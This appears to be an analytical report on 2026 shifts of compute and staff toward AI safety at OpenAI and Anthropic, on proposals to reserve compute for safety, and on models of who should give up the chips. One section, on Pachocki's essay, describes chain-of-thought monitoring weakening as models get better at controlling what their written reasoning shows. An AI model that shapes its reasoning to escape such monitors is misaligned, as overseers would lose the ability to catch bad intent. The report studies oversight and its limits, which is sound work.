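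The size of the shift depends just as much on which compute Chen was counting. If he meant only research compute, and research takes half of the total, the shift would be 2.5 to 5 percent of all the compute OpenAI uses. OpenAI could also reach such a figure by counting safety tests it would have run anyway before releasing Astra.

### What researchers take with them

Staff are easier to track than chips, because a person who joins a safety team leaves other work. OpenAI moved engineers to security work after the breach. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports documented workweeks, the time that researchers spent on each area. Workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. They grew significantly faster after OpenAI's response to the breach.

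The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who had worked on something else. For example, if safety teams logged 100 workweeks in January and 177 in September, and new hires supplied 40 of the additional 77, the other 37 would have come from researchers who left other areas. Only the researchers who changed areas are evidence of a transfer, and the areas they left may not have shrunk if those areas were hiring too. Hiring new people for safety work doesn't remove researchers from other areas, although those areas might have wanted to hire the same people.

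Some of the rise could come from changes in how people describe their work. An engineer might have recorded securing a training environment as infrastructure in January but as safety after July. Reclassification is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though, because OpenAI was visibly rebuilding its safeguards during this period.

Researchers who move to safety work now also take compute with them. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, 62 percent more than in September. At that rate, a hundred researchers would use about $60 million worth in a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.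 A company that moves an engineer to safety therefore transfers much more working capacity than it would have a few years ago, if the new team has useful work for agents.

### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release began, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay. Pachocki believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. He also wants governments, outside auditors or international bodies to enforce such standards. Kahn (2026) reports this last point in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, alongside the company's figures on how fast its research is speeding up.

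He worries most that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking its models. If training rewards only a reasoning model's result and ignores its written steps, or chain of thought, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of those steps, and a monitor can look for it there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning product from users, mainly so that nobody would press the company to make the reasoning look nicer.

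Monitoring models' chains of thought now works less well. Agents mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer leave the reasoning entirely alone. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. Better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning, leaving less to monitor. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress in general.

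If he is right, monitoring research helps capability development. OpenAI could not use Astra freely in August because it lacked safeguards for such a model, and better safeguards would have let researchers return to it sooner. Moving chips from training to monitoring can then let the next training run start sooner. This still takes chips from capability research in the short term, but a company might do it purely out of self-interest.

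Pachocki adds that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples are human feedback training, which was key to early AI assistants, and monitoring models' reasoning, which became possible only when models began to reason in words. The InstructGPT results support the first example. Both methods, however, succeeded commercially or grew out of a commercial success, and he helps run a company that sells the models. He would be less likely to cite alignment research that improved no product. He warns that alignment may not stay far enough ahead of capability, and does not claim that progress in capability is enough.

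According to the essay, OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he does not think that greatly speeding up this research is the right choice for researchers as a group. He hopes for common standards because companies that slow down together can all keep their positions. A company that slows down alone gives up its position, so a voluntary transfer at one company may not last.

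Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused more on this, but he considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. A researcher who wanted chips for mathematics would therefore be competing with alignment research and with research on self-improvement, which is also capability work.

### Anthropic's delay and its new safety staff

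Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

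According to Amodei's essay, dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and more than 100 others were to follow. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that the hundred have already moved, but Amodei described a plan, which is weaker evidence than a completed transfer. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, using a definition that included security. Even if the true number was twice as high, another hundred people would be a large increase. They would all come from work on making models more capable or running them.

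Much of the new work is security. InfoCity reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and is introducing isolated groups of computers to protect its data. Preventing model theft can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. If Anthropic counts only work such as alignment and interpretability as safety research, engineers who fix vulnerabilities may not raise its 6 percent share.

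It is less clear where the chips went. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Chips meant for the large run could have gone to that research, to customers or to alignment experiments. Anthropic is short of compute, and OpenAI's chart shows how quickly researchers use any that becomes free, so most of the chips probably did not go to safety work.

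Anthropic can also make up some of the lost time. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold each year. If its supply of chips grows at the same rate, it will have about 17 percent more of them after six weeks:

4^(6/52) = 1.17

A run that would have taken 12 weeks in November would then take a little over 10 from January if it used the same share of the chips, so the model would be finished about four weeks late instead of six. Smaller experiments during the delay might improve the training method and reduce the loss further.

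Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. But after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (WPXI). If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic can therefore give up real progress by making the transfer and still improve its models faster than it did a year earlier.

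### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research on making later models more capable, though alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps AI-assisted research from accelerating itself too quickly and gives people time to study the model. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

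How much research time the 14-day rule directly loses depends on how much a new model speeds up research. If the new model makes researchers 20 percent faster than the old one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose a week even under the 14-day rule.

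Safety researchers gain less from the exemption than it might seem. Teams can share a trained model, like a cleaned dataset, without leaving less for each other, so the safety team would have had the new model on the same day without the rule. The rule restricts capability research but gives safety research only a head start. The safety team gains more if the capability team leaves some of its chips unused during the two weeks, but the capability team can keep using them with the previous model.

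Someone also has to decide which research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides this for itself, and Pachocki's examples show how difficult the decision is. A researcher who wanted to develop a new form of human feedback training on the eighth day could honestly call it alignment, though it might also improve the product.

### Whether outsiders can believe the companies

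Almost all these figures come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Some products still came out during the supposed slowdown, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better.

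The best evidence for the delay is the stock market filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. A false statement in such a document can have legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. The filing also weakens the suspicion that the company made up the delay for the publicity on 30 November, because it came five weeks earlier. It does not confirm the exact dates or the number of staff who changed jobs.

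Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay, but the rise doesn't show whether investors minded the delay or liked it. They had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes. The essay's other proposals may also have affected the price.

A more serious objection is that the companies gain from the rules they ask for. Critics call this regulatory capture, when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues in response to Amodei's essay that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let established companies keep out new competitors. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop an AI system. David Sacks made a similar complaint before the delay.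 In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" as part of a regulatory capture strategy. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger.

Anthropic could be sincere and still gain an advantage. A waiting period for everyone would slow Anthropic too, and the proposed minimum of 60 days is more than four times as long as the one it has adopted. But if all the leading companies wait equally long, those in front stay in front, and a company that has already delayed its own training has less to lose from a law that makes its rivals do the same. Le Pogam also has a commercial interest, because he runs a business that strict rules could hurt. Engineers could have left pretraining for security under either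 motive, so none of this has much bearing on whether they did.

Other critics think Anthropic has given up too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier sets an example that others have to follow. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing towards superintelligence it makes others race too. Amodei's best evidence for the idea comes from recruiting. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Safety work would then help a company attract the engineers who build its models. thezvi worries that some candidates praise the practice only to fit in.

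### Rivals that kept going

Anthropic's example has so far had a limited effect on Google, whose products show no sign of a slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releases are an imperfect measure, because most of the training happens earlier, and Google could have moved staff to safety without announcing it.

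The evidence on Meta is mixed. In August, PYMNTS described the company as accelerating, in contrast to OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the wider industry didn't need to slow down.

How long the transfers last will depend partly on rivals. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, so the warning does not prove that this has happened, but it does show that Anthropic expects the two kinds of work to compete. If Google's models pull ahead in the spring, Anthropic's managers will have a strong reason to send some of those hundred engineers back to pretraining.

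## Proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety

A minimum share of compute for safety would be harder to abandon than the voluntary transfers of 2026 if it applied to every leading company. Researchers have proposed several such minimums, and Li Gan has modelled who should give up the chips. The earliest proposal covers both safety and ethical use, while later work covers only safety research.

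### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The money would pay for research on making AI systems safe and for tools that help governments manage them. Examples include tests of whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous skill, and defences against cyberattacks, biological threats and large influence campaigns. They caution that some problems may need breakthroughs and that technical work may not solve them in time.

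A company could partly meet a budget target for safety by hiring people instead of buying chips. But The Indian Express reports that compute is Anthropic's largest expense, so a third of its research budget would buy a lot of chips. Tom's Hardware calculated Anthropic's research and internal compute at $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026, and a third of that is nearly $2 billion. At the 6 percent share that Anthropic reported for one week in July, safety research would have received about $360 million, so the company would have to multiply its safety compute by more than five to reach a third.

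A company could comply with this proposal without cutting its capability research. For example, a company that spends $2 billion on capability research and nothing on safety could add $1 billion for safety, though it might otherwise have used that money to train a stronger model.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

One option proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cut compute for capability research much more deeply. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for domestic regulation. One would require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers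 and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. The company could instead donate the safety compute to non-profit groups. Capability research would get at most 5 percent.

The following table applies both proposals to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. The current figures are rough because they take safety's share from the July week and count internal use as capability research.

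| | Customers, including free users | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimated split | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| The AI Futures Project's minimums | at least 70% | at least 25% | at most 5% |

Safety research would get a similar share under both proposals, but capability research would get almost nine times as much under the first. The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research, and its proposal reserves most of the compute for customers so that companies can still earn money while they do less research.

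A company could try to get around the customer minimum by, for instance, selling its model's output to an outside firm and buying it back as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with roughly a senior employee's access would check how the chips were being used.

The group says it is unsure about its numbers. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it for capability, and raise it to 25 percent only after the rule had proved workable. It also thinks a fixed percentage causes most of its delay too early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would prefer extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with alignment. Ideally, it would cap the risk each company may cause at around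 1 percent a month and have outside assessors judge that risk. But such judgements are subjective and harder to make than measuring a share of compute, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and moving compute and staff away from that research only when a company crosses one, rather than reserving a share in advance. The resources would go either to wider use of existing AI or to making automated research safer. This avoids slowing useful work that turns out to be harmless. But a company could comply by using the resources to serve more customers, and safety research would then gain nothing.

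### Gan's model of one company

Gan models the compute of a single company over a period in which AI progresses from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The shares of the company's compute always add up to one:

research share + safety share + customer share = 1

The shares start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. The model therefore assumes that the three uses compete for chips, so its results can't be evidence that they do. But it can show how much each side would lose from a transfer.

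The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it uses:

research speed = model productivity × (research share × total compute)^(1/2)

Model productivity grows tenfold over the period, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose a regulator moves 5 points of compute from capability research to safety research. The research share falls from 50 to 45 percent, and research slows to this fraction of its original speed:

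√(45 / 50) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

Cutting the chips used for capability research by 10 percent therefore slows that research by only about 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months in the scenario, which further reduces the company's delay, to about 18 days. Even if the company halved capability research's share of compute, it would finish only 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if its compute did not grow.

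The same 5 points double the compute for safety research, but they don't double what it learns. Half of its learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half also follows a square root:

0.5 + 0.5 × √2 ≈ 1.21

Safety knowledge therefore grows about a fifth faster. If customers gave up the 5 percentage points instead, safety would gain just as much from the extra chips and no advance would be delayed. Customers' share would fall from 45 to 40 percent, and the value of their service would fall by about 6 percent, because it also scales with the square root of their share.

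The AI Futures Project's minimums are far more drastic. Cutting the research share from 50 to 5 percent would slow research to about 32 percent of its original speed, and by Gan's formula the company would finish about 15 months late. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. But the group assumes that its safety minimum would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. On that assumption the delay would be about 10 months, within Gan's limit, though the same spillover would make the rule less effective at slowing capability work.

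### Who should give up the chips

Customers get less service during the 18 months if the chips come from those used to serve them, and they wait longer for better models if the chips come from capability research.

Slowing research also gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it keeps each existing model in use for longer, with more opportunities for something to go wrong. In Gan's main comparison, the extra time matters more, and a percentage point of compute taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

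Whether that justifies the delay depends on how the company can use its research chips once the period ends and it no longer needs capability research. If all of them can serve customers, the customers' share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. Each month of delay then deprives customers of a lot of compute, so it is better to take the chips for safety from their share. But chips built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If the customers' share has to stay at 45 percent, they lose little from a delay, and it is better to take the chips from capability research. The two options are equally good when the customers' final share is 63.5 percent.

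Gan's main results limit customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This limit and several other assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Gan's main value | Research should pay even if all its chips can later serve customers | Customers should pay even if none of them can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research's share of compute | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
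| Exponent linking compute to research speed | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% | above 30.2% | no such point given |
| Productivity of safety research, relative to the main scenario | 100% | no such point given | below 13.6% |

The exponent determines how much a transfer slows research. With an exponent of 1, a 10 percent cut in compute would slow research by 10 percent, so taking chips from researchers would delay their work much more than with a low exponent. The customer limit arises because customers value their remaining chips more as they lose others, and eventually slowing the research is the smaller loss.

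The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value. If value followed the fourth root of service instead of the square root, the compute for safety should come from capability research in either case, while if it followed the three-quarters power, the compute should come from customer service. The answer is the same for any takeoff period between 9 and 36 months and any initial level of danger.

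### What the risk figures mean

Gan adds up the danger over the period and converts the total into a probability:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

The main scenario starts at 75 percent, which corresponds to a total danger of about 1.39. Safety knowledge that halved this total would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 50 percent. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. These are the results when customers may lose 11.5 percent of their service:

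| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75% |
| About 15% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| About 26% for safety at first and 5% later, taken from customers | 52.1% |
| Safety share adjusted in twelve stages, taken from customers | 51.0% |
| Twelve stages, taken from research as well, if its chips can't later serve customers | 50.1% |

Customers lose the same amount under all the new rules, so most of the difference comes from timing. The twelve-stage rule that takes compute from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point. Early safety knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less when they give up compute early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models.

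This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to begin at 5 percent and rise to 25, unless the increase happens before the 18 months begin. The group also thinks capable models will be useful for alignment, which is a reason to do more safety research later. In Gan's model, raising safety research's compute relative to customers' over the period could be worthwhile only if the research becomes more than three times as productive in that time, and nobody knows whether it will.

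Slowing research makes a bigger difference when the limit on customers' losses is much higher. At a limit of 69.1 percent, the best customer-funded rule leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Also slowing research lowers that chance to 21.1 percent if the research chips can later serve customers and to 14.5 percent if they can't.

These figures are results of a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage customer-funded rule lowers it to about 14 percent. The model also can't show that safety research works, because the effect of that research is an input. The 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project example in which strict precautions lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a year-long pause would have the same effect and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

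If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk at full speed would be 97.9 percent, and a rule reserving 14.5 percent of compute for safety would lower it only to 96.8 percent. Customers would give up about two months of service for a reduction of only 1.1 percentage points. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If all of the danger continued, the same rule would leave a risk of more than 99 percent.

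### What the accounts show

Anthropic's single pool of compute fits Gan's model, but its stock-market filing is less clear on whether chips used for research could later serve customers. Unmet demand suggests that customers would use the extra capacity. However, Gan also cites the company's warning that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The model's starting shares fit Anthropic poorly. According to Gan, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026, below the model's 45 percent. The rest, at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Because this exceeds the 64 percent in the table of assumptions, Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research.

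Excluding free users, the share is at least 66 percent by Tom's Hardware's calculation. If 6 percent of that was safety research, about 62 percent remains, just below the point at which the answer changes. The true share could be higher, but the 66 percent also includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which isn't research. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute. Gan's method can't settle the question unless Anthropic separates these uses in its accounts.

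Epoch AI's estimates, which Gan cites, vary just as much. OpenAI devoted about three quarters of its compute spending to research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025, while Anthropic devoted about 60 percent in 2025. On these figures, OpenAI's compute for safety should have come from capability research in 2024. In 2025, the right source would have depended on whether OpenAI's research chips could be used to serve customers. A law that permanently named one source could be out of date within a year.

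The accounts also show how hard it would be to reserve 70 percent of compute for customers. Anthropic would need to roughly double the share that serves them, including free users. Some of the extra capacity would meet demand it now turns away, but it would probably have to cut prices to sell the rest. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues (2025) that a 10 percent price cut increases the use of language models by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. At that rate, price cuts would bring in many more users but little more revenue. Customers would benefit, but the rule would raise companies' income less than the AI Futures Project hopes.

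### How rivals change the choice

Gan models a company that faces a deadline but no rival that reacts to it. Other economists model the race between developers. Gan lists *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), among the models of why developers may neglect safety. In a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, companies choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and a planner can make that choice for them.

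An invented example shows why the companies and the planner might choose differently. Two equal companies, A and B, are racing for a market. The winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and if they tie, each gets 60. Nobody gets anything after a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is 50 percent if neither company moves 5 points of compute from research to safety, 60 percent if one does and 70 percent if both do. A company that does this alone loses the race. Multiplying each prize by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the average results:

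| | B keeps the chips in research | B moves them to safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the chips in research** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets 60, B gets 12 |
| **A moves them to safety** | A gets 12, B gets 60 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

A and B each get more by keeping their chips in research, whatever the other does, so they end up with 30 each. Both would get 42 if both moved the chips to safety. A minimum share for all companies would give them the better result, because neither could gain by keeping its chips in research while the other moved them. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem when they warn that cautious developers risk "falling behind competitors who are willing to take more risks".

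The example depends on the two companies being close. If A were a year ahead, an 18-day delay would not make it lose the race, and it could do the extra safety research without a rule requiring it. Safety research that also made A's models more useful, as InstructGPT's training did, would also reduce the loss.

Anthropic seems to see itself as being in a close race. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company as having no plan to slow down by itself and as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic did postpone a training run on its own that autumn, but only by weeks, whereas a minimum share of compute for safety could bind it for years.

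Competition also affects where a company would get compute for safety. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic sells less service than customers would buy because it values a chip more for research than for the revenue it would earn. Without regulation, such a company would rather take the chips for safety from customers than from capability research, since its place in the race depends on that research. A regulator who wanted the same amount of safety research but also counted the danger to everyone else would, in Gan's view, take them from capability research.

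A national rule would not bind foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group concludes that the US could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. A minimum share of compute for safety might therefore last only until the US lost its lead, unless China adopted one too.

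### Checking the shares

Outsiders can measure how much compute a company has more easily than they can tell how the company uses it. Gan cites research showing that compute is detectable and countable, that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference. But a company also uses inference for its own research, so heavy inference use doesn't prove that 70 percent of its compute went to customers.

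Separating safety research from capability research is harder still. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and the company will always know more about them than the regulator. Anthropic doesn't yet keep the records that an audit would need. Gan quotes its statement that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the 6 percent for safety relied on best-effort labels that had no legal consequences. Under a 25 percent minimum, a company with 1,000 chips would have to use 250 for safety research, but it could label 100 of its capability chips as safety and use only 150 for real safety research.

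The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 would not prevent this. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan notes, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether a company publishes the work it does with its safety compute, instead of whether that work is really about safety. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for the chips and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would let a company withhold some code, such as code that revealed a model's design, but would make sure that it published any capability progress.

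Publication also has drawbacks. A company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which makes the experiments less relevant to the models it sells. Any capability advances that emerge become available to everyone, including developers abroad. Publication removes the reward for disguising capability research as safety work, but it doesn't reward good safety research, so a company that only wanted to comply could use a quarter of its chips for large, uninformative experiments and publish them all.

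The group instead proposes that auditors confirm the work is safety research and estimate how much it also advances the company's models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum accordingly. Gan's results suggest that this estimate would be worthwhile. If the regulator must choose a fixed rule in advance without knowing whether safety work speeds up capability, the chance of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than under the best informed choice. In the tested cases, learning whether safety work has this effect would eliminate the increase, while learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

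Other rules need less classification. In a companion paper, Gan describes what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one. If companies could use only older models for AI research, auditors would check which model the researchers were using. During a complete pause, with all compute serving customers, auditors would check only that no chips were training or improving a model. The pause would therefore be relatively simple to enforce, but it would leave no compute for safety research.
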